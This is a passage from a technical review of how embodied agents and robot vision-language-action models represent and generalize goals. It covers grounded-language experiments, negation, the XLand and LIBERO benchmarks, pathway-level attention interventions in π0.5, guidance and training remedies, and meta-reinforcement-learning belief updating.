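In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) put an agent in a room with two objects and gave it an instruction such as "pencil" or "blue chair". The agent earned 1 point for picking the right object and lost 1 for picking the wrong one. The vocabulary included 40 shape words and 13 color words, and about a tenth of the color–shape pairs, such as "red ladder", never appeared in training. In the tests, both objects came from these held-out pairs, so the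 agent couldn't find the target by ruling out a familiar object.

The agent handled the new pairs well, even when training contained only pairs and never "red" or "ladder" alone, so it must have learned what each word contributed. After learning "larger" and "smaller" on ten kinds of object, it applied them to five new kinds almost perfectly. With "lighter" and "darker" on new colors, it beat chance but made mistakes. These results are averages over the best five of 16 training runs with different settings, so a typical run may have done worse.

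The agent learned nothing from reward alone in millions of episodes. It learned only when it was also trained to make predictions, such as what it would see after its next action. How the view changes when the agent turns left doesn't depend on the instruction, so this training gave the network some knowledge of the world independent of any goal. But the same network also learned the instructions, and the tests could not show whether it kept them separate from its knowledge of the world.

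Agents don't always handle new pairings of verb and object so well. In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017) trained an agent in a world built with Minecraft on some combinations of three verbs (visit, pick up, transform) and seven kinds of object. The agent succeeded in 99.8% of trials on the trained combinations and 34.8% on the untrained ones.

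They then added a training objective based on analogies. The network turns each task g into a list of numbers φ(g), and the objective pushes these lists toward

φ(pick up, pig) − φ(visit, pig) ≈ φ(pick up, sheep) − φ(visit, sheep)

If the network has learned any three of these tasks, the equation determines the fourth. Two further terms stop the network from satisfying the equation by giving every task the same list. Success on the held-out combinations rose to 99.5%.

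The researchers had to know in advance which analogies were true. In another experiment, "interact with" meant picking up some kinds of object and transforming others. Training with analogies within each group raised success on held-out objects from 2.2% to 99.7%, but the analogies also gave the network information about which group each object belonged to. The analogy objective separates the verb from the noun within the goal, which doesn't show whether the goal is separate from the agent's knowledge of the world.

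To handle lists of instructions, Oh and colleagues added a second network that reads the list, keeps a pointer to the current instruction and gives the first network one task at a time. After training on lists of four, the agent completed 75% of lists of 20 familiar instructions and 56% of lists of 20 that included new ones. Boxes worth a bonus sometimes appeared at random. In one run, the agent was told to pick up two pigs, stopped to deal with a box and then went back to the pigs. The pointer stayed on the pig instruction throughout. The design therefore keeps the list and the agent's place in it separate from what the agent is currently doing.

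### What the training world contributes

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, kept the agent's network nearly the same and varied its experience. In a simulated 3D room, the agent learned to find 43 kinds of object and to lift 31 of them. It then lifted the other 12, mostly vehicles such as a toy helicopter, with near-perfect accuracy. In a similar test, it put objects on a bed or a tray over 90% of the time, though it had only lifted those objects before. Lifting was easy here because the movement hardly depended on the object's shape.

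The putting task had two versions, one in the 3D room and one in a flat 9 × 9 grid seen from above, to compare the two worlds. In each, the agent learned to put three objects on a bed and to lift seven others but not put them on it. It was then tested on putting those seven on the bed. Training accuracy was at least 93% in all three conditions below.

| World | Accuracy on the seven held-out objects |
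| --- | --- |
| Grid seen from a fixed point above | 0.40 |
| Grid whose view moves with the agent | 0.60 |
| 3D room seen through the agent's eyes | 0.63 |

The moving view probably helped because the agent was always in the same place in the picture. The view showed only part of the grid, which might have forced the agent to remember more, but a larger moving view that always showed the whole grid did just as well (0.64). Moving around also helped. An agent that walked up to objects chose correctly among new color–shape pairs every time, while a nearly identical network trained on single still images did so 80% of the time.

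The same agent design can generalize well or badly depending on the world it is trained in, so a failure in a flat grid is weak evidence about what the design could learn in other worlds.

### Learning the word "not"

Hill and colleagues had an agent learn the meaning of "not", which a rule or a program supplied in the logic-based systems of an earlier section. The agent stood in the 3D room with two different objects. For the instruction "find a box", it had to go to the box and look at it, and for "find a not box", it had to go to the other object. In training, the agent received plain instructions for every object and negated instructions for only some. The test used negated instructions for eight objects, such as a teddy and a racket, that the agent could already find by name.

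| Objects with negated instructions in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With two objects in the room, guessing succeeds with probability 0.50. The agent trained on six objects did worse, so when told to "find a not racket" it went to the racket more often than to the other object. It always followed the negated instructions from training. Hill and colleagues suspected that it had learned "not box" as a label for the other five training objects.

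León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found support for this. Their agents moved around a grid and received tasks such as "copper~", meaning "get something different from copper". The test maps contained two objects that had not appeared in training, one worth a reward and the other a penalty. A "reliable" instruction pointed to the reward and a "deceptive" one to the penalty. An agent that follows instructions should do well with reliable instructions and badly with deceptive ones, while an agent that ignores them should score the same with both. The table shows results for one network trained on 20 objects, scaled so that moving at random scores 1. "Stopped early" means the network is the version from training that did best on a separate set of objects.

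| Version | Instruction | Reliable | Deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to the end | Get X | 3.08 | 1.34 |
| Trained to the end | Get something other than X | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| Stopped early | Get X | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| Stopped early | Get something other than X | 3.09 | 1.26 |

The network that trained to the end followed plain instructions but tended to do the opposite of negated ones. León and colleagues conclude that it had stopped treating "~" as a separate symbol and instead treated "copper~" as a single word for the set of all training objects except copper.

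This failure is informative because two different internal structures fit the training data equally well. With six objects, a network can learn six names and one rule for "not", or it can learn twelve unrelated codes, six of which stand for sets of objects. Both structures produce perfect behavior on the six objects, so only a test with a new object can distinguish them. A network that learns the twelve codes is a lookup table for the meanings of instructions, though it navigates the grid perfectly well. It may even hold each goal in a state that someone could overwrite. But it has no separate "not" that someone could combine with "racket" to make the goal "not racket".

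The failure also developed late in training. León and colleagues note that their networks could collect more reward on training objects if allowed to overfit, so an agent can lose the ability to pursue new goals while its training score is still rising.

The comparison with the earlier result isn't exact, because Hill's agent knew each test object by name, while in this grid the instruction was a picture of the object, which makes an unfamiliar object easier to match. Even so, negation generalized from as few as six objects when the network's image filters lined up with the tiles of the grid. That network scored 2.20 with reliable negated instructions and 0.44 with deceptive ones. A standard network without the alignment ignored the instructions completely and collected more reward, scoring 3.82 and 3.81.

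### Finding the target and finding the way

gSCAN, the grid-world benchmark introduced by Ruis and colleagues, shows failures in both parts of the job. Its network read a command, looked once at the grid and wrote out the whole sequence of actions, which it had learned by imitating correct sequences. Apart from the tests already described, the results were as follows.

| What training left out | Correct sequences (%) |
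| --- | --- |
| Red squares as targets | 24 |
| Pushing a heavy square that the agent had only pulled | 93 |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 23 |
| "Cautiously", except for one example | 0 |
| "Cautiously", except for 50 examples | 5 |
| Routes of more than 15 actions | 2 |

The network handled only the heavy square well. In training, heavy objects had taken two pulls to move one cell, and the network correctly pushed the square twice. This agrees with Hill and colleagues' results on lifting and putting, where the agent also applied a familiar action to a new object.

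Ruis and colleagues checked which grid cells the network's attention weighted most heavily. When it failed on red squares, it had attended mainly to the correct target in 47% of cases, and when it failed on yellow squares, in fewer than 1%, so it often had the wrong goal on these tests. When the target was to the southwest, the network attended to the correct cell but got no action sequence right. It usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then didn't turn, and in 63% of trials it ended in the target's row or column. Attention is indirect evidence, but it suggests that in these cases the network had identified the goal and lacked a way of computing routes. A planner with the same goal would only have needed to combine "west" and "south".

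The network struggled with red squares, whereas Hermann and colleagues had success on new color–shape pairs. The difference may be due to variety in training, since gSCAN has four colors and three shapes where their world had 13 and 40, and the number of examples mattered a great deal for "not". Ruis and colleagues also tried adding training examples made by swapping phrases that occur in similar sentences. This raised success on red squares to 79%, but partly by putting the phrase "red square" into training, so it is weak evidence that the network learned to combine the words itself.

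### Goals written as predicates

The largest of these experiments took place in XLand, a family of 3D worlds with ramps, movable objects and other players, which Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built for *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Goals in XLand are made of predicates instead of ordinary language. A predicate is a statement, such as "I am holding a purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the red floor", that is either true or false at a given moment. Each test goal had up to three alternatives, each requiring up to three predicates to be true at once. In hide-and-seek, the seeker's goal is "I see my opponent" and the hider's is "my opponent does not see me". The agent earns a point for every moment its goal is true, but it never observes these points while playing, so it has to judge from the picture whether it has succeeded.

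About 200 predicates can be combined into more than 10¹⁸ goals. Stooke and colleagues held out 1,678 computer-generated pairs of a game and a world, each played with seven sets of other players, as well as 42 games designed by hand, including capture the flag. During training, a program continually chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The final agent scored at least one point in every computer-generated task that a person could solve, though it never scored in some of the hand-designed games. One point is a weak test, since a game lasts 900 moments, but on half of the computer-generated tasks the agent scored at least 112% of the best score estimated from a mixture of earlier agents. On a selection of the hand-designed games, it reached about 39% of the theoretical maximum, and 77% after half an hour of extra training on each.

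XLand's designers built some separation between goal and memory into the agent's network. The memory takes in images and the feel of held objects but never receives the goal. A separate part encodes the goal and uses it to pick out what is relevant in the memory. Replacing this arrangement with a simpler one lowered the score on the agent's weakest tasks by about 30%. When a goal offers several alternatives, the agent also estimates how well it would do by pursuing each one. In one game, it set out to put a black pyramid on an orange floor, saw a yellow sphere, and switched to another alternative, taking the pyramid to the sphere.

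In 500 simple tasks, the researchers replaced the goal a third of the way through, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as one whose memory they wiped at the moment of the change, so remembering the old goal did not hurt its performance. But an agent that had learned the layout during the first third might have been expected to do better than one starting fresh, and this one didn't. The test shows that the goal can be replaced, but gives little sign that useful knowledge of the world carried over.

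They also grouped similar patterns of activity inside the network to see whether they could guess a fact about the game from the group with at least 80% accuracy.

| Fact | Memory | Goal encoder | After the two combine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the agent is holding something | yes | no | yes |
| How many alternatives the goal has | not reported | yes | no |
| Whether all predicates in the goal are tracked correctly, including unused alternatives | no | no | no |

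The agent represented the world and its goal in different places, as its architecture would suggest. After combining the two, it tracked whether its goal was currently satisfied. It also correctly tracked the predicates of the alternative it was pursuing, but apparently not those of the others. So by the time it chose an action, its representation of the world was already specific to its goal. However, the method is crude and may miss information that the agent does represent.

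Some failures came from the world rather than the goal. When the target lay across a chasm, the agent fell in and could not get out. The training worlds had contained no places that the agent could not leave.

### Agents that start from a pretrained model

These networks were small by current standards, and their trouble with "not" or "red square" does not predict what later agents will do. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is built on the company's Gemini model, which has learned a great deal of language before it plays any game. It follows instructions in commercial 3D games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind tested it in games it had not been trained on and in worlds newly generated by another model, Genie 3, and reported that it completed tasks in the unfamiliar games more often than the original SIMA from 2024.

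The games meant to be unfamiliar to SIMA 2 may, like the beets in the MESA benchmark, have been covered in its pretraining data. One was based on Minecraft, which people have described at great length online, so the newly generated worlds are a better test. An experimenter could also adapt the six-object experiment by inventing a kind of object, teaching the agent its made-up name, and then asking for something that is not of that kind.

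## Robot models given new instructions

Robot policies can also start from a pretrained model, as the vision-language-action models (VLAs) in the held-out tests did. Some carry out new instructions well, but others often repeat a task from training in the same scene or reach for where the requested object used to be.

### From a vision-language model to a robot arm

A vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a vision-language model, trained on a very large collection of images and text to answer questions about pictures. The network cuts each image into patches and each sentence into words or parts of words. Each piece becomes a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. In a process called attention, the network uses a set of weights to determine how much information each token takes from every other, so the token for "bowl" can draw on the patches that show the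 bowl.

Engineers then add a part that outputs movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design, used in a model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The model joins a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to an "action expert" with 860 million. The action expert takes the larger network's internal activity as input and produces the next 50 movements at once. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five small steps until they form a sensible sequence, a method called flow matching. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these movements, then the model takes in new camera images and computes a new sequence.

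Training is mostly imitation. People steer robots through tasks by remote control, and training adjusts the model to raise the average of

log π(next movements | recent images, instruction)

over the recordings. The vision-language part already connects the word "beet" with the look of a beet, and recordings of apples and cups can teach grasping. A network that combined the two could pick up a beet on request, without a single recording of beets.

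But this objective does little to train the model to use its knowledge of words when the scene already reveals the task. Training on movements can also damage that knowledge. π0.7's training therefore prevents the action expert's errors from changing the weights of the vision-language part, which instead learns by predicting movements encoded as discrete symbols.

### What π0.7 can do

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it was trained on. It succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on unseen tasks, or on known tasks with a type of robot that had never done them.

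In four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from training, the robot followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5 and π0.6 did. It also outperformed them on indirect requests, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker and wiped headphones with a cloth, none of which the company had set out to record. One robot with large industrial arms folded shirts, although all the folding data came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, against 80.6% for ten expert operators who were also folding on that robot for the first time. It gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, while operators of the small robots usually tilted the gripper.

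In two tests, the researchers asked the robot to do the reverse of what it had done in training. It had put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin, and it had moved food from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on both reversed tasks. For the microwave task, though, the researchers also had to give π0.7 goal pictures, drawn by a second network, of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues call these pictures critical for success on that task. The second network could turn "microwave to fridge" into a suitable picture, and π0.7 could move the food once it had the picture, but the words alone did not reliably produce the right movements.

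Such a picture is the closest thing to a separable goal in this system. It is a distinct state that passes from one network to another, and it could be replaced without changing either network. But each picture shows a state only a few seconds ahead, and the first network generates it from the current scene, so it contains much of the scene as well as the goal.

π0.7 also needed help with longer tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, which Ai and colleagues attributed to the number of steps involved. It could when a person talked it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a separate network to give these instructions, without recording any new movements, and the robot did about as well as it had with the person.

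It is hard to say how new these tasks were because, as Ai and colleagues write, their data contain so many scenes and behaviors that related skills may appear under another label or as part of another task. The robot recordings contained no air fryer tasks, for example, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the model may mostly be "remixing" familiar skills, and that this is the essence of compositional generalization. Whether the skills are new matters little to a user, but it matters more for understanding how the model stores its goals. A model that recalls a similar recording and adapts it would also succeed on many of these tasks.

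One controlled comparison suggests that variety in the training data matters. When the researchers retrained the model without the 20% of the robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, its performance on short unseen tasks fell substantially. Removing a random 20% lowered performance much less.

### Robots that repeat the old task

Most tests of whether VLAs use their instructions rely on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. Researchers train a pretrained robot model further on LIBERO's demonstrations, then change the test. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) first removed the instruction, then built LIBERO-CF, which has 50 new instructions for LIBERO's familiar layouts. For example, a scene in which the robot had practiced moving one object might come with a request to move another. The table gives success rates for three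 models.

| Model | Trained tasks | Trained tasks, no instruction | Goal suite, no instruction | New request: did the new task | New request: did the old task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Without any instruction, π0.5 still completed more than half of its tasks, except in the Goal suite, where all the tasks share one scene. There it scored 10.2%, about what a robot would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. This agrees with the information bound from an earlier section.

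When given a new request, π0.5 did the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9% of the time. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because its success on one group of new requests rose from 24.4% to 54.4% when Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task involved. Part of that gain may come from chance, since a robot that grasps something regardless of the request has fewer wrong things to grasp.

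π0 is the odd one out. It loses most of its success without an instruction, so it depends on the words far more than the other two models, and yet it seldom does what a new instruction asks. Depending on an instruction and following it are evidently different things.

In the InstructMove controls of Zhao and colleagues, π0.5 reached for something even when the named object was absent, so although instructions can steer its tendency to grasp, they can't stop it.

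LIBERO-PRO's Position test swaps objects, and its Task test changes the request. Scores on both vary considerably between papers. Xu and colleagues reported 0% for π0 on both tests, while the later *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 7.5% on Position and 24.7% on Task. Averages also hide large differences between objects. On the Task test for the Object suite, π0 succeeded in 94% of trials when asked for alphabet soup and in none for the other nine objects, presumably because the soup happened to be where π0 had learned to find it.

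### Two shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues investigated what guided the arm when it went to the wrong place. They ran six vision-language-action models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows the arm's destination even if the grasp fails.

On the Position test, five of the six models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 trials, and never on the object itself. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. But this test can't show why the arm returns to the old position, because that is both where the scene's usual task happens and where the requested object used to be.

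The tests changed the request but kept the scene, using cases where the robot could go to three distinct places. Suppose a robot has practiced fetching soup in one scene and juice in another, and is now asked for juice in the soup scene, where the juice stands off to one side. It could go to the soup's place, to the spot where the juice stood in the juice scene, or to the juice itself. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

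| Model | Trials | Place of the scene's old task | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models use what Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. They recognize the scene and do what they practiced there, whatever the request. The other three use an instruction shortcut. When asked for juice, they move the arm to where the juice used to be. This explains the odd results for π0, which needs its instruction to choose a place but does not check what is there now.

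The instruction shortcut is easy to mistake for instruction following. In a sense, π0 does have a goal that can be replaced at will, but each goal has its own stored location, just as each column of the four-rooms lookup table has its own copy of the walls. A new instruction sends the arm to a new place, which is the right place if nobody has moved the objects. An experimenter who changed only the instruction and left every object in its usual position would therefore conclude that the goal was replaceable, without detecting the stored locations.

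### The words reach the arm by two routes

π0.5 sometimes reached the moved object, which none of the other five ever did on the Position test. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at attention inside the network. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention that the words "wine bottle" gave to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Over nine objects, the name's attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the average for the image, and only 1.3 times when the instruction named a different object. In the other models that they measured, the first figure lay between 0.8 and 1.5. The base version of π0.5 already showed the pattern before any training on LIBERO. The vision-language model underlying π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 has it too, so it seems to have survived robot training in π0.5 and not in the other two.

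So π0.5 can often find the named object in the image, and its arm usually goes elsewhere. There are two possible explanations. The information about the object's position may never reach the part that controls the arm, or it may reach it and lose out to something else. To decide between them, Zhang and colleagues intervened on the network. An instruction can influence the movements of π0.5 by two routes:

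- In the grounding pathway, image tokens read the instruction, and the action expert then reads the image tokens. This can mark the patches that show the juice.
- In the direct pathway, the action expert reads the instruction itself, without going through the image.

They blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, leaving the images and instruction unchanged. They ran 200 trials of the Position test for each condition. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where another task had trained the arm to go, so a grasp there might be a coincidence. The first column excludes these grasps, so it can show fewer reaches than the model has completed tasks.

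| Blocked in π0.5 | Reached the moved object | Went to its old place | Completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Without the grounding pathway, all 29 reaches disappeared, so the arm must already have been using information about where the object was. Without the direct pathway, reaches more than doubled and task completions rose from 15 to 81. The same instruction was pulling the arm two ways, toward the object by one route and toward its old place by the other. (With both routes blocked, the arm still went to the old place in 86 trials. No instruction reached the action expert in those trials, so part of the pull must come from the scene.)

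In a further experiment on what the direct pathway carries, the robot had to fetch orange juice, but the researchers let the action expert read an instruction for a second object while the image tokens still read the one for juice. The arm went to where the second object had been in 16 of 50 trials, and never did so when the action expert read the juice instruction or none. When the image tokens read no instruction, the arm went there in all 50 trials.

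None of this was visible in the original scenes. π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct pathway blocked, and in 213 of 250 trials in a repeat with the grounding pathway blocked. When the object is in its usual place, finding it and remembering where it was lead to the same movement, so success in training does little to favor one over the other.

π0.5 is a mixture of planner and lookup table, one of the possibilities described in the first section for the four-rooms network. Part of it works somewhat like the planner. Given an object's name, this part finds the object in the current scene and steers toward it, so its movements change automatically when the scene does. Another part works like the lookup table, with a destination stored for each name. Only the intervention revealed both parts, since the model's failures on the Position test would suggest that it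 has only the table, and its successes on familiar scenes would suggest a planner.

"Locates the object" needs some qualification. The evidence shows that the word attends to the right patches and that blocking the route eliminates the reaches, but not that the network holds anything like a stored intention to fetch the juice. The ability also varies between objects. The name "barbecue sauce" drew no more attention to the sauce than the names of other objects did, and π0.5 never reached the sauce once it had been swapped with another object. In π0, blocking the direct pathway produced no reaches because there was no grounding to uncover.

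### Correcting each route separately

Zhang and colleagues turned the two blocks into a correction that needs no training. At each step of flow matching, the action expert computes a velocity v, the direction in which to adjust its draft of the movements. The researchers compute it two more times, once with the image tokens unable to read the names of objects and once with the action expert unable to read the instruction. The differences measure what each route contributes:

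v_grounding = v − v(image tokens cannot read the names)
v_direct = v − v(action expert cannot read the instruction)

The corrected velocity adds more of the useful contribution and takes away the harmful one:

v_new = v + 5 · v_grounding − v_direct

On the Position test for the Object suite, a method called Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) raised the rate at which π0.5 reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. The researchers chose PSG's weight of 5 using tasks that overlapped with the test, but π0.5 also reached the right object more often on trials with no overlap, up from 18.2% to 42.5%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%, and each computation took about 50% longer.

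PSG doesn't change the weights, so any ability it brings out was already in the network. Reaches for the milk rose from 0 in 50 trials to 46, while reaches for the barbecue sauce stayed at zero. On π0, the method produced 6 reaches in 500 trials. How much PSG helps therefore depends on whether robot training has left the link between word and object intact.

The robot also fails more often when an object has been moved farther. In a scene where the researchers left the old place empty, π0.5 reached every object moved less than 20 centimeters, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 centimeters, and 24% of those moved farther. PSG raised the last two figures to 100% and 50%. When the researchers supplied the true direction to the object instead of the network's estimate, the rate for the farthest group rose to 81%, but the robot completed only 18% of those tasks. Zhang and colleagues stress that failures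 after a move need not mean missing skills. That is right for the shorter moves, but for the longer ones the robot seems to lack some of the skill too.

### Other remedies

An older form of guidance treats the whole instruction as one signal. Fang and colleagues' Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) computes movements with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

a_new = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

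When ω is above 1, the instruction influences the robot's actions more than it normally would. On LIBERO-CF, CAG raised π0.5's success rate on the new task from 13.2% to 16.8% and lowered the rate at which it did the old task from 60.9% to 43.5%. A version that gets a_without from a separately trained model with no language input did better, succeeding at the new task 21.7% of the time and doing the old one 36.2% of the time. On real robots, that version raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

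However, the difference that CAG exaggerates includes both routes, so if the instruction's main effect is to recall an old location, CAG strengthens that effect too. In Zhang and colleagues' Position test, CAG cut π0.5's reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 in 50 trials to 5, and most of the other grasps were of the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

LangForce uses training instead of guidance to make a VLA's movements depend more on the instruction, and it shows the same trade-off. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on the three shorter LIBERO-PRO suites, it averaged 23% on the Task test, against under 1% for π0.5, but only about 8% on the Position test, against 25% for π0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on language that it neglects the visual cues it needs when objects move, which fits the instruction shortcut well.

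A more direct remedy is to train the model in scenes where several tasks are possible, so that it has to use the instruction. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on simulated scenes of this kind and tested it on a real robot, which had to pick one of five objects from among similar ones.

| Demonstrations used in training | Reached the right object (of 50) | Lifted it (of 50) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 real | 19 | 11 |
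| 200 simulated | 26 | 11 |
| 2,000 simulated | 28 | 15 |
| 2,000 simulated and 200 real | 34 | 18 |

The simulated demonstrations were better than the same number of real ones for finding the object. But they also covered a wider range of objects, which Zhao and colleagues credit for the gain, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having several possible tasks.

Instruction-following may also not transfer from one scene to another. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained a single policy on one scene where only the instruction identified the task and on others where the layout was enough to identify it. The policy did the instructed task in 98% of trials in the first scene, but in none of the trials in the other scenes when they swapped the instruction. Success in an ambiguous scene is therefore weak evidence of how the same robot will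 behave in a scene where the layout already suggests a familiar task.

Some researchers instead weaken the visual cues. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied cases where something irrelevant, such as the camera angle, always accompanies one task in training. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training that predicts the task from the image tokens, and adjusts the image part of the network to make that prediction harder. The image then becomes an unreliable guide to the task, and the instruction is easier to use. The table shows averages over three training runs for tests in which two tasks had swapped camera angles.

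| Model | Training | Success, swapped angles | Followed the angle, not the words | Success, familiar angles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | ordinary | 10 | 0 | 62 |
| SmolVLA | scrubbed | 73 | 0 | 74 |
| π0 | ordinary | 0 | 99 | 70 |
| π0 | scrubbed | 48 | 0 | 69 |
| π0.5 | ordinary | 0 | 100 | 66 |
| π0.5 | scrubbed | 28 | 28 | 45 |

On a real robot that had learned to associate the color of a cup and the background with a direction, scrubbing raised one model's success on swapped combinations from 0% to 100%. Results for π0.5 were unstable, and one of its three runs kept following the camera angle about 90% of the time. All the experiments used only two tasks, and none moved an object away from the location implied by the instruction. Scrubbing targets reliance on scene cues, so a model that relies more on words afterward might still move the arm to the object's old location.

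Gerigk and colleagues also found that the camera angle could still be read from the image tokens after scrubbing, although the network no longer acted on it. Similarly, π0.5 had information about the moved object that seldom determined where the arm went. A better vision-language model also does not guarantee a better robot. Gerigk and colleagues built versions of SmolVLA on several vision-language models, and the one with the best scores on general vision and language tests produced a robot that rarely succeeded and often followed the irrelevant cue.

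The action expert in a robot model usually starts from random weights. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes it quick to pick up visual shortcuts, and that its errors then damage the vision-language part of the model. Their method, APT, first trains the action expert on images and movements without instructions, so that it learns how robots move, and only then adds language. In a pick-and-place test, adding this first stage to the same design raised success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers. On the three shorter LIBERO-PRO suites, APT's success rate averaged about a third on both the Position and Task tests, compared with 25% and under 1% for π0.5.

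Zhang and colleagues' evaluation was less favorable to it. They ran the same tests on all of these methods except LangForce and scrubbing, and on RSS, another method that needs training and strengthens the influence of language. The table gives success rates.

| Method | Extra training | Original LIBERO | Position | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | – | 96.7 | 31.7 | 29.6 |
| π0.5 with CAG | no | 87.7 | 29.6 | 32.1 |
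| π0.5 with PSG | no | 95.2 | 44.7 | 34.3 |
| RSS | yes | 96.6 | 46.1 | 37.1 |
| APT | yes | 96.1 | 18.8 | 30.9 |

APT and π0.5 did about equally well when the request changed, but APT did much worse when objects moved. It is unclear why the two papers disagree so much. For example, π0.5's score on the Task test differs between them by almost 30 points. In this comparison, PSG gained 13 points on Position without any training, almost as much as the best trained method, but less than 5 points on Task. Even the best methods failed more than half the time on both tests, on tasks that π0.5 completes 97% of the time with the objects and instructions it trained on.

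## Agents that infer their task from experience

The agents described so far received their goals as inputs. Designers can also hide the goal, so that the agent has to infer it from the rewards it collects as it acts. Or they can reward the same thing throughout training, until the agent pursues it without instruction.

What an agent's success shows depends on how the agent gets its goal. An agent that receives its goal as input may only be passing that input along, as the four-rooms lookup table does. An agent that has to infer its goal gets no such input, so if it goes straight to the right room on its second attempt, it must have stored something during the first. Some internal state then represents the task, though that state could be a memory of the rewarded route. An agent whose goal was fixed by training may have no separate record of it, because the weights that contain its skills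 can also determine where it goes.

### Updating a belief about the task

Meta-reinforcement learning trains one agent on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. An ideal agent of this kind would keep a belief, meaning a probability for each task it might be facing, and update it by Bayes' rule:

P(task | evidence) = P(evidence | task) · P(task) / P(evidence)

Suppose an agent starts at the northwest center of the four rooms and doesn't know whether its goal is the northeast or the southwest center. The two are equally likely, and each is six moves away. Reaching the correct one gives a reward of 2, and each move subtracts 0.1. The agent tries the northeast first. If it gets no reward there, the probability of the southwest rises from 0.5 to 1, and the agent walks the twelve moves to that goal. Its return is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 if the first guess is right and 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 if it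 is wrong, or 0.8 on average. In the next episode it goes straight to the goal and gets 1.4, the same as an agent that knew the goal from the start.

If the right goal pays on only 80% of visits, an empty visit is weaker evidence:

P(northeast | no reward) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

A second empty visit lowers the probability to 0.04.

This belief is a good candidate for a separable goal because it consists of two probabilities and contains nothing about the walls. It leaves out the walls only because the two tasks share a map. If the tasks also differed in which doorway was closed, the same belief would cover both the goal and the world. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf et al., 2019) defines the belief in this broader way, over both rewards and transition probabilities. An inferred state therefore represents whatever varied between the training tasks, which may or may not be the goal.

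Computing the best behavior given a belief about the task is impractical for all but the smallest problems. A common shortcut is posterior sampling, in which the agent samples one task from its belief, acts as if that task were certain, and then updates the belief. If the agent samples only once per episode and picks the wrong task, it wastes the rest of the episode.

### From RL² to the Adaptive Agent

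Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The network received its last action and reward as inputs and kept its memory when a new episode began in the same environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the weights slowly over many environments, after which the weights stayed fixed and only the memory changed. On random problems with ten states and five actions, the network did better than algorithms hand-designed for such problems with 10 episodes per problem, and slightly worse than the best of them with 100.

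They also tested it in small mazes with a target in an unknown place. In mazes it had not trained on, its successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The paths did not get shorter after that, perhaps because training had allowed only two episodes per maze. Sometimes the agent lost track of the target and searched for it again.

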